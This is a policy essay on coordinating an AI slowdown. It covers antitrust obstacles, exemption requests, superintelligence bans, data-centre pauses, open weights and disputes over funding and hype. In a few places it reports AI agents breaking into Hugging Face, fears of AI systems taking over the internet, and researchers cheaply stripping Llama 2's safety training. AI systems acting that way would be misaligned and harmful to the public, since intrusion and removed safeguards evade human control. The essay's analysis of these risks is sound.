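In June 2026 Anthropic called for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause in AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By the end of July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to help build the means to slow AI down if necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories. They said that "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone.

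An invented example shows why. Suppose two companies share a market worth $100 billion. If they develop AI at the same speed, each gets $50 billion. If one races while the other slows down, the racer gets $80 billion and the other gets $20 billion. Racing also makes accidents more likely, so suppose each company that races adds $20 billion to each company's expected losses. The table shows what each company ends up with, in billions of dollars.

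| | Company B slows down | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A slows down** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 0, B gets 60 |
| **Company A races** | A gets 60, B gets 0 | A gets 10, B gets 10 |

If B slows down, A gets 60 by racing and 50 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 10 by racing and nothing by slowing down. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both race and get 10, although each would get 50 if both slowed down.

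A promise to slow down does not help, because each company still gains $10 billion by breaking it. A binding agreement with a penalty above $10 billion makes slowing down the better choice, whatever the other company does. If the penalty were $30 billion, for example, A would get only $30 billion by racing against a slower B, instead of the $50 billion it would get by slowing down too.

The result would change if racing added more than $30 billion to a company's own expected losses, because the company would then do better to slow down even if its competitor did not. Anyone who takes the companies' warnings literally might therefore ask why none of them has stopped. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei's concern is sincere but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic answers that stopping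 alone would only change who was in front and might let less careful developers catch up.

The table also leaves out people outside the two companies. They would probably suffer most of the damage from a serious accident, so a speed that suited the companies could still be too fast for the public.

### Why a slowdown could be an illegal cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors by a "rule of reason", weighing their benefits for competition against the harm. But courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal whatever their purpose, including agreements to fix prices or limit output. If several AI companies agreed to stop developing and releasing models, a court could treat that as an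 agreement to limit output.

The companies might lose even under the rule of reason. In a 1978 case, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that engineers who competed on price would do worse work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI companies, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who had never dealt with those companies. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation and triple damages.

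The legal risk also depends on how firmly the companies commit. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which evaluators test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and other developers stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The scheme raises little legal concern if each company decides for itself whether to stop. It raises more if each company signs a contract with a shared auditor, and most if the companies sign an agreement with one another. The firm commitments that would make a pause work are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement.

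A price-fixing cartel has the same structure as the AI example in the table. Two cement makers may both earn more if they keep output low, but each is tempted to sell more than it promised, so they need a way to punish cheating. Their extra profit comes from customers, whereas the AI companies in the example gain by avoiding accidents. But a real slowdown could also save the companies money on chips and electricity while customers waited longer for better products. A judge would find it hard to separate those savings from the benefit of avoiding accidents.

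### The request for an exemption

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the agents that broke into Hugging Face had shown what a badly aligned group of AI systems might do. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over the entire internet. He thought the 2023 call for a pause had made little sense, because researchers could have learned little from the weak models of the time, but he argued that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger.

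Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would seek agreement with countries such as China. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei wrote that parts of the second were "legally challenging" and would need government support. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), Amodei wanted a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety.

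Three days later Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of such requests. The FTC is one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. He objected to companies asking for regulation and an exemption together. New rules could keep competitors out of the market, and the exemption would let existing companies cooperate.

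The Trump administration also dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, which reports that AI companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. This went well beyond Amodei's narrow waiver. The administration had been wary for months. In April, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division warned companies about unlawful collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

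Critics on the left reached much the same conclusion. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, published in The American Prospect, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) called the companies' plans "cartelization" and wanted the government to use existing laws instead. They suggested that the real motive might be financial, because Anthropic and OpenAI spend so much on development. A slowdown would cut costs, but that motive is harder to attribute to Anthropic, which Karpf says had just had two profitable quarters.

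Hanley and Rao (2026), in their Washington Monthly article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption "a ruse". Both have worked at the Open Markets Institute, the anti-monopoly group that joined the People's AI Action Plan. But they also offered a way to organise safety talks until Washington had better leadership.

On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging an agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. They want triple damages and a court order to stop it. The plaintiffs rely on the companies' public statements, not leaked emails or secret witnesses, and treat Amodei's essay as an offer and OpenAI's response as acceptance. They do not call the safety concerns fake. Two days after the essay appeared, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. The next day, its policy chief, Chris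 Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

Companies that publicly praise the same idea have not necessarily agreed to anything. Lehane's statement is stronger evidence, but the consumers would still need to show that the companies had agreed to limit development rather than just discussed how to test for dangers. The lawsuit shows why a company might want legal protection before such talks.

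Antitrust specialists mostly prefer narrower measures to an exemption. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of expert opinions, most respondents opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it intends to challenge a plan. One respondent warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, similarly argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests. An earlier article in Lawfare proposed a safe harbour like the one that lets companies share information about cyber-attacks.

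A narrow letter about sharing test results would give companies little new power. A broad exemption would limit each company's freedom to race, but it would give the leading companies more collective power over customers, suppliers and smaller competitors. The exemption would not help the data labellers in Nairobi, who might have fewer employers to choose from if the companies cut their work at the same time.

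### Limits set by government

Felstead would prefer Congress to require developers to stop when a model crosses a defined danger threshold. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear. A law would also deal with the problem in the payoff table, because the government could impose the penalty. Voters could remove the people who set the limit, which they cannot do with Altman or Amodei.

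The White House instead chose a voluntary accord, which Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September. It covers internal controls, audits and supervision by company boards (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu 2026) summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, called self-regulation by large technology companies "a proven failure" and asked Congress to act (ABC News 2026, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*). A voluntary accord leaves the payoffs in the table almost unchanged.

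Karpf has the same doubt about Amodei's embedded evaluators. Banks tolerate supervisors in their offices because the government requires it and can fine them. Evaluators without that support would depend on the company's goodwill, and if they earned a fifth of what its employees did, many would eventually apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's audits of the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed.

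In June, Amodei proposed that the government should be able to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines legislation that includes compulsory risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still calls stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable".

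The investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, argues that such rules would shut out start-ups and open models. Amodei replied that the effect depends on what the regulation contains, and that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies (Fortune (2026)). Both can be right, depending on the rule. A fixed ceiling on capability would let smaller developers catch up with the leaders, while a limit on how fast each developer could improve would tend to keep them in their present order, with Anthropic near the front.

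Lawmakers could combine a limit on the pace of AI development with competition rules. The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* proposes, among other measures, keeping companies that develop large models out of related markets, stopping chip designers from investing in AI developers, and examining mergers and partnerships more strictly. These measures would directly reduce the leading companies' power, but they would not make models safer.

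Government limits would therefore resolve the concern about a cartel and, within one country, much of the concern about a race. Power would still be concentrated, because some of it would simply move to officials, who could apply the limits harshly to a company they disliked. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that this is a real danger. A limit set in Washington would also affect people in Lagos and Jakarta who had no vote on it.

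### The campaign to ban superintelligence

Some safety advocates think slowing AI development is not enough. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would outperform people at nearly every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep control of it, and until the public strongly supported building it. The 2023 pause letter had asked for only six months, which would have ended whether or not safety had improved.

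The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and Russell, as well as Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, former Obama national security adviser Susan Rice, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. More than 100,000 people signed within weeks. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign, although several of them had signed the extinction statement in 2023. Several were openly pursuing the technology that the ban would have stopped them from building.

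The institute required public support as well as expert certification of safety. This would let people refuse superintelligence for reasons such as unemployment or loss of freedom, even if they accepted that it was safe. The statement did not specify who would measure public support or whether people outside the richest countries would count. A decolonial critic would want both questions settled before agreeing that "the public" had decided anything.

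The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 repeated the call for a ban and added demands for off-switches on powerful systems, protection for children and legal liability for companies. One of its five parts, on avoiding concentration of power, opposes AI monopolies and government bailouts for AI companies. Bannon and Rice signed this too, along with trade unionists, religious leaders and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff.

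Unlike the September letter to the Senate, the declaration combined anti-monopoly demands with a call to ban superintelligence. Its coalition is also politically broader, ranging from the nationalist right to the labour movement. But its best-known supporters are mostly American, and agreement between Bannon and Rice is weak evidence of what people in Kenya or Chile want from AI.

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, took the idea to Congress on 3 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that they proposed an immediate pause on advanced AI, a permanent ban on superintelligence, and government cooperation with other countries to stop anyone from building it. Sanders argued that if company leaders admitted they were losing control of their technology, society should not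 let them make it more powerful. He also said that humanity's future "cannot be left in the hands of a handful of Big Tech oligarchs".

The first argument depends on AI being dangerous, so it would apply equally to a model built by a university or a public agency. The second is about who decides, and would hold even if the technology were harmless. Casar gave a third argument, that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck", in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Proposal Would Forbid 'AI Oligarchs From Building Machines Humans Cannot Control'* (2026). Together, these arguments make the proposal the clearest attempt so far to combine fear of losing control with opposition to corporate power, although some critics on the left think it repeats the industry's hype.

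A ban on superintelligence would deny a possible future product to the few companies able to build it. They would keep their present models, data centres and customers, and the accompanying pause could protect them from new competitors. If superintelligence is impossible, as some decolonial critics believe, the ban alone would change the industry very little.

Enforcing an AI treaty would give governments more power, because inspectors would need to know who owned large numbers of advanced chips and what they were training on them. Small projects such as Gebru's cluster would probably be far below any sensible threshold for inspection, but a national laboratory in India might not be. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is an awkward precedent, because it lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons while forbidding others to acquire them, and India has refused to join it for that reason.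 An AI treaty could cause the same resentment if it let American and Chinese companies keep the most capable models and stopped everyone else from matching them.

### Data-centre pauses

A pause on building data centres has support from people who would not sign a statement about superintelligence. Residents worry about electricity bills, water, noise and the loss of farmland. Environmental groups object to new gas-fired power stations. Some workers fear that the computers inside data centres will replace them, and point out that a finished data centre employs few people. Construction unions often oppose a pause because construction can provide years of work.

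Local opposition to data centres was effective before it became a national issue. Data Center Watch, which tracks these disputes, counted $64 billion worth of American projects that developers cancelled or delayed amid local opposition between May 2024 and March 2025. In December 2025 more than 230 environmental and other groups asked Congress for a national moratorium, and Sanders also called for one that month. Bannon opposes the data centres too, which makes him and Sanders allies on this issue as well as on superintelligence.

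Some safety advocates who want slower progress favour data-centre pauses because training a frontier model takes enormous computing capacity, and a building is much easier to see than a training run. Bernie Sanders combined safety arguments with labour and environmental ones in March 2026, when he and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop the construction of AI data centres until Congress passed laws to protect workers, consumers, the environment and public safety.

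Supporters of a data-centre pause could disagree about when to end it. If a company offered to pay for its own power station, recycle its water and hire local people, many residents might accept, and an environmental group might too if the power were clean. Someone who wanted to slow AI down would gain nothing, because the company could still train the same model. A law that made chips much more efficient would also divide them, because it would reduce strain on the electricity grid but speed up progress in AI.

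In April 2026, Maine's legislature passed what would have been the first statewide moratorium on large data centres. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, objecting that it made no exception for a project planned at a former paper mill in the town of Jay. The dispute was not about what the computers would be used for.

Pauses on data-centre construction give local communities bargaining power against some of the world's richest companies. They also make existing data centres more valuable, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google own many of those. Start-ups that rent computers from these companies might pay more. The companies could also move capacity from serving customers to training new models, so a pause might raise prices long before it slowed research.

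Companies might also build elsewhere, perhaps in the next county if a town rejects a data centre, or in Chile, India or the Gulf if there is a national pause. This would not resolve decolonial critics' concerns if the water then came from a poorer community with less power to refuse. The bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez tried to prevent this by barring exports of AI chips to countries without similar protections. That would reduce the incentive to move, but also let the United States decide which countries' laws were good enough.

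### Open-weight models

Some critics of the large companies want to spread AI more widely instead of slowing it down. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers do not have to worry that the developer will raise the price, read their data or withdraw the service. A hospital could keep patients' records in its own building, and a university could examine how the model works and adapt it to a language the developer had neglected.

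Jacaranda Health, a nonprofit in Kenya, adapted Llama, Meta's open-weight model, to Swahili to help answer questions from pregnant women and new mothers. Training such a model from scratch would have cost far more than a health charity could afford. Jacaranda still depended on Meta for the original model, but Meta could not switch off the copy Jacaranda already had.

In October 2023 the Mozilla Foundation published a statement in favour of open AI. Its signatories, who included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, warned that hasty regulation could concentrate power and harm competition. They also argued that outsiders could find dangers more easily if they could inspect the models. The secret loyalties that *AI-Enabled Coups* warns about would be harder for a company to hide in a model that thousands of researchers could study.

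The safety objection to open-weight models is that nobody can recall them. A company that finds criminals using a model on its own servers can block their accounts or change the model, but it has no such control over copies that people have downloaded. People with a copy can also remove the safeguards. In 2023 researchers stripped the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200, while keeping most of its abilities. That model posed fairly little danger because it could not do very much, but using the same method on a model expert in biology or hacking could be much more serious.

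Amodei told the Senate that open-source models are "going down a very dangerous path". The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* connects this to his commercial interests, and argues that only rich companies could afford the independent testing he wants. The article has a point about cost, though lawmakers could exempt small models or pay for the tests. Anthropic would gain if governments restricted free alternatives to its products, so its proposals deserve careful examination, but a dangerous model would still be hard to recall once it had been openly released.

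Open weights also do less to spread power than their supporters sometimes suggest. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), who argue for governing AI through anti-monopoly law, warn of the "false promise" of relying on open-source competition. A company can give away a model while a few others still control the chips and cloud services needed to run it. The company can also stop releasing new versions at any time, or set terms on who may use the model. Meta's licence for Llama 2 required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission.

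Openness can conflict with decolonial aims too. If Te Hiku Media released its Māori recordings or a speech model without conditions, a large foreign company could build a product from them and sell it back to Māori speakers. A federation of small groups might therefore choose open models from large developers but keep its own data closed. The two choices would be consistent if the aim is to give power to communities that have little of it.

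Open models would also weaken any coordinated slowdown. Axios notes that Chinese open-weight models are catching up with the leading American models and spreading advanced abilities beyond any single company's or government's control. In the payoff table, this is like adding a third company that has not signed the agreement and gives its products away. The first two would gain less time by slowing down, and they would have more reason to break the agreement.

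Restricting open weights would shift power from developers such as Meta and DeepSeek, and from the people who adapt their models, to companies that sell access to closed models. Unrestricted release would shift power the other way, but it would also help fraudsters, hackers, and governments that want surveillance tools without a supplier who might object, many of whom would buy chips from Nvidia.

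A possible compromise is to judge each release by how much danger it adds. If people can already download several equally capable models, releasing another adds little danger, and a ban would mostly protect the sellers of closed models. If a model is the first that can help an amateur make a biological weapon, its developer could keep the weights private until defences improve. Jacaranda could still have built its Swahili assistant under such a rule, because it needed a cheap, adaptable model rather than the most capable one in the world.

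## Reasons for distrust: funders, company ties, ideas and hype

Many people who want to limit the power of AI companies refuse to campaign together because they doubt one another's motives. Critics of the AI safety movement say that a few billionaires fund it, that its experts work for the companies they warn about, that its ideas descend from eugenics, and that its warnings help sell AI. Safety advocates say these critics dismiss evidence and attack people instead of arguments. The charge about company ties has the most evidence, while the charge about hype became much weaker in 2026.

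### Who pays for each side

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest funder of AI safety work. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving (2025) takes credit for getting the field started in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT.

Open Philanthropy's influence in Washington became controversial in October 2023, when Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Open Philanthropy had effectively created the Horizon Institute for Public Service the year before and set aside nearly $3 million for its first fellows. By the time of the article, Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators who led Chuck Schumer's work on AI legislation each had a Horizon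 fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license advanced AI, had a Horizon fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that only a few companies could meet the terms of a licence, so licensing would entrench them. A congressional watchdog called Horizon's fellowships a conflict of interest. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered that it did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks or send them to particular offices. However, Open Philanthropy said in an August 2022 document that the programme would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, and that it valued "ideological diversity".

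*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) called the influence covert. That is too strong for the fellowships, since Horizon listed its fellows on its website. It better describes how Jeff Alstott of the RAND Corporation, a large think tank, circulated a licensing proposal that April. He said about 40 congressional staff had seen it, and he asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said the document was not yet final.

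Two months later, Bordelon (2023) reported in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* that Google and Microsoft were also helping to pay AI staff in Congress through a science nonprofit. Congress has too few technical experts of its own, so anyone with money and an interest in AI can offer to supply them.

The table lists some of the money that each side's opponents mention. The Open Philanthropy figures come from Politico.

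| Date | Donor | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Elon Musk | Future of Life Institute | $10 million |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30 million |
| By 2019, and 2021 | Open Philanthropy | Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology | $97 million |
| 2021 | Musk Foundation | Future of Life Institute | About €3.5 million |
| 2021 | Vitalik Buterin, a cryptocurrency developer | Future of Life Institute | Tokens worth about $665 million |
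| December 2021 | Ford Foundation, MacArthur Foundation and others | DAIR | $3.7 million |
| Late 2022 | Open Philanthropy | Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million |
| April and May 2023 | Open Philanthropy | RAND | $15.5 million, for AI and biosecurity |

Critics of the pause letter emphasized Musk's gifts to the Future of Life Institute, but the institute owes most of its wealth to a far larger gift from Buterin. It would be fair to object to that reliance on one donor. In July 2025 the institute gave Musk's company xAI a D for safety, a lower grade than it gave Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

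DAIR and AI Now have wealthy backers too. One of DAIR's first funders was the Kapor Center, whose founder made his fortune in software. The MacArthur Foundation has supported AI Now. In October 2025, ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, pledged $500 million over five years to give the public more say over AI.

Safety groups have much more to spend. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. If the ten foundations spread their pledge evenly, they will spend $100 million a year, less than a third of what Coefficient Giving committed in 2025. Safety groups also have other donors. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports that Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors,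 directed over $60 million in 2025.

The AI industry's allies now make the same charge about funders. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a New York Post article on a Bull Moose Project report, which claims that a network of donors around Coefficient Giving has spent $5.9 billion. That cannot all have gone to AI policy, because Coefficient Giving had given a little over $4 billion to all its causes by November 2025, including malaria vaccines and farm animal welfare.

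These sums don't prove that any recipient changed its views for money. Donors mostly pick people who already agree with them, but their choices determine which concerns have full-time staff. Raji told Politico that the civil-rights groups were far less organised than Open Philanthropy's network. With a fraction of its budget, they could hardly have matched it.

### Jobs and investments at AI companies

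Open Philanthropy's connections to AI companies went beyond its grant to OpenAI. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. In 2023, one of Open Philanthropy's senior staff sat on Anthropic's four-member board. Holden Karnofsky, its former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once been Dario Amodei's roommate. Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic.

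Moskovitz told Politico that any profit from the investment would go back into his philanthropy. This answers the suspicion that he wants to get richer, but his philanthropy will still have more to spend if Anthropic does well. Open Philanthropy also denied that the rules it favoured would help the leading companies, saying that those companies would bear the costs and smaller ones would not. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had opposed licensing that June, saying it looked like "picking winners".

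Jobs are a closer tie than grants. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that he thought the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years was above 10%. Many people wondered why he still worked there. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), the British writer Richard Seymour explains that people like Hubinger think worse developers will build the technology if conscientious ones hold back, so they treat the danger as the reason to continue. OpenAI's founders reasoned this way about Google's DeepMind in 2015. People may make this argument sincerely, but those whose salaries depend on it also have a financial interest in believing it.

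Company ties can also limit what safety advocates ask for. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*, one participant cites the campaigner Holly Elmore's account that many institutions would not fund public campaigns for a pause because they feared losing their influence inside the companies. The participant calls this "an unhealthy dynamic".

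But safety researchers have repeatedly acted against their employers' interests. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024 and said that safety had taken second place to products. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI the same year and refused to give up his right to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. That June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for a right to warn the public about dangers. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies later supported SB 1047, which OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed.

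The most recent case is Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Futrelle (2026) reports in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* that Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI, a previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Within days, researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind said they were leaving to join METR, which evaluates AI models independently.

These people were probably sincere, since few would risk a fortune to advertise a former employer's product. But their sincerity does not show that safety researchers are independent of the companies. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI, and most safety researchers at the companies have not resigned. Anthropic's support for SB 53 does not show independence either, because the law required little that the company was not already doing.

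Some critics have worked for the companies too. Gebru and Mitchell led Google's AI ethics team until December 2020, when Google ended Gebru's employment after a dispute over *Stochastic Parrots* and described her departure as a resignation. It fired Mitchell two months later. Gebru therefore has personal experience of how little an internal team can do when its findings embarrass the company. Meredith Whittaker was working at Google and Kate Crawford at Microsoft when they founded AI Now.

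### The TESCREAL argument

Gebru and Torres object to the ideas behind the AI safety movement as well as to its backers. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a 2024 article in the journal First Monday, they group together transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human biological limits. Effective altruists try to find how to do the most good with their money and careers. Several of the other movements look forward to superhuman intelligence or the settlement of space.

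Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People from these movements founded, funded or inspired the main efforts to build general AI, and much of the work on its dangers.
2. The movements descend from twentieth-century eugenics and keep some of its assumptions, including the ranking of people by intelligence and the hope of producing a superior kind of human.
3. People who pursue a future based on those assumptions will harm or neglect the groups that eugenicists despised, and will gather power for themselves.
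4. Therefore nobody should try to build general AI, and people from these movements should not be trusted to make it safe. Developers should build systems for defined purposes instead.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, whose own sympathies are mostly with AI safety, discusses Torres's view in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). According to Häggström, Torres expects safety advocates who now want a slowdown to rejoin the race as soon as they think they can control the result. Torres also considers superintelligence an inherently Western and colonial project. This connects the argument to the work of decolonial critics, who also ask whose idea of progress AI companies are pursuing.

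There is good evidence that these movements shaped the AI industry. Häggström concedes that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement and kept racing to develop AI. He adds that safety advocates long avoided talking about slowing AI down because they did not want to seem hostile to technology.

Some of the movements have a real link to eugenics, but for others the link is weak. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, later became president of Britain's Eugenics Society. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* brought many people into AI safety, listed among possible existential risks "dysgenic" pressures, meaning that less intelligent people might have more children. But effective altruism draws at least as much on arguments about what rich people owe the poor. Coefficient Giving says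 its global health grants have saved more than 100,000 lives, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that people from these movements neglect everyone eugenicists looked down on.

Even a proven link would not discredit a policy. Francis Galton, who invented the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical methods of correlation and regression. Researchers now use those methods to show that an algorithm discriminates against black patients, and Galton's role does not make their findings false. Similarly, a rule requiring companies to report dangerous incidents protects the same people whoever first proposed it.

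An idea's origin matters more when its supporters' values affect what they would sacrifice. Some longtermists count everyone who might ever live, and Emily Bender mocks one estimate of 10⁵⁸ people. By that estimate, a project that reduced the chance of extinction by only one in 10⁴⁰ would save an expected 10¹⁸ lives, over 100 million times the number of people alive today. Someone who took this calculation literally could justify almost any harm to living people, and a decolonial critic would expect those with the least power to suffer it.

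Most proposals for AI safety do not depend on this calculation. Häggström still believes the longtermist argument but has become less keen on using it in public, because a danger that could within years kill people alive today is reason enough to act.

It is hard to say how many safety advocates hold these ideas. Häggström says that many safety researchers have a background in effective altruism and longtermism, but the wider movement is more mixed. Probably few of the pause-letter signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed are transhumanists, and probably few of the trade unionists and religious leaders who want to ban superintelligence are either. The label therefore fits some founders and large donors much better than the people who sign their letters. It is a reason to ask Coefficient Giving what future it wants, but a poor reason to distrust a union that supported SB 53.

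Häggström also accuses Gebru and Torres of quoting Geoffrey Hinton unfairly. Hinton had said that being replaced by digital intelligence was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but added that these were happening now and "need to be confronted urgently". Gebru and Torres omitted that qualification, making Hinton sound indifferent to bias.

### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". A company exaggerates what its product can do, a critic believes the exaggeration and warns about the consequences, and investors conclude that the product is very powerful.

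Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, DAIR's research director, applied the idea to existential risk in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. They describe today's AI as elaborate autocomplete that often invents facts, and treat talk of extinction as part of the sales effort. Seymour agrees that such talk helps sell AI, arguing that a machine able to destroy humanity sounds like one worth enormous investment, but he accepts that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball likewise argues that the industry has imposed the extinction story on everyone else.

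Seymour's version is more plausible than an accusation of fraud, because sincere people can help sell a product without meaning to. But a warning can help a company and still be true. Physicists who warned about atomic weapons in the 1940s also made governments more willing to pay for nuclear research.

Much of the industry does not seem to find extinction warnings useful. Nathan Leamer, who runs the pro-industry group Build American AI, complained to the New York Post about an "ecosystem pushing AI doomerism" that would make America fall behind. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has helped fund a campaign against the state laws that safety advocates want. If the warnings were mainly advertising, people who profit from AI would have less reason to spend millions opposing the people who make them.

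Other criticisms of hype do not depend on whether AI is dangerous. LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble Not the Apocalypse* argues that employers use the threat of replacement by AI to make workers accept lower pay and harder work, and that some companies quietly rehired staff they claimed to have replaced. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) argues that exaggerated claims encourage armies and hospitals to use AI before it is ready.

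Some on the left think hype is the wrong target. *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* argues that AI is a series of political projects, and that ending the exaggeration would solve hardly any of the problems they cause. This position is safer for anyone who objects to corporate power, because it still holds however much the technology improves. For example, a company that uses AI to watch its workers does more harm if the AI works well.

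### The quarrel over Bernie Sanders

The argument about hype extended to Sanders once he started to repeat Hinton's warnings. *Bernie Sanders Falls for Mathy-Maths and Doomer Gloom* (Muldowney, 2025), published in Bender and Hanna's newsletter, criticised a report in which Sanders's Senate committee staff predicted that AI could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. The faults it identified were serious. The staff had interviewed no workers facing replacement, had quoted estimates from Amodei and Musk, and had relied on ChatGPT's own analysis of which jobs it could do, which is poor evidence of how many people it can replace.

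Muldowney nevertheless backed several of the report's recommendations, including a 32-hour week, profit-sharing, a tax on robots and a doubling of union membership. The newsletter's position on labour policy was close to the senator's.

Their disagreement widened in spring 2026. Sanders hosted a discussion of existential risk with Max Tegmark, the Canadian AI researcher David Krueger and two Chinese experts. Bender and Hanna (2026) played clips of the discussion in a podcast episode, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, and responded to them with Nathalie Maréchal, a technology-policy researcher.

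Their best argument was about responsibility. Maréchal said that people discussing nuclear weapons never treat the bombs as if they made the decisions, whereas Sanders's guests blamed a future machine and put too little blame on its builders and sellers. Hanna added that Krueger talked about autonomous systems when he should have asked who connects them to important infrastructure. She also doubted that Tegmark would mind the companies' power if they stopped trying to build superintelligence. But the Future of Life Institute's March declaration had also opposed AI monopolies, although Tegmark did emphasise superintelligence at the event.

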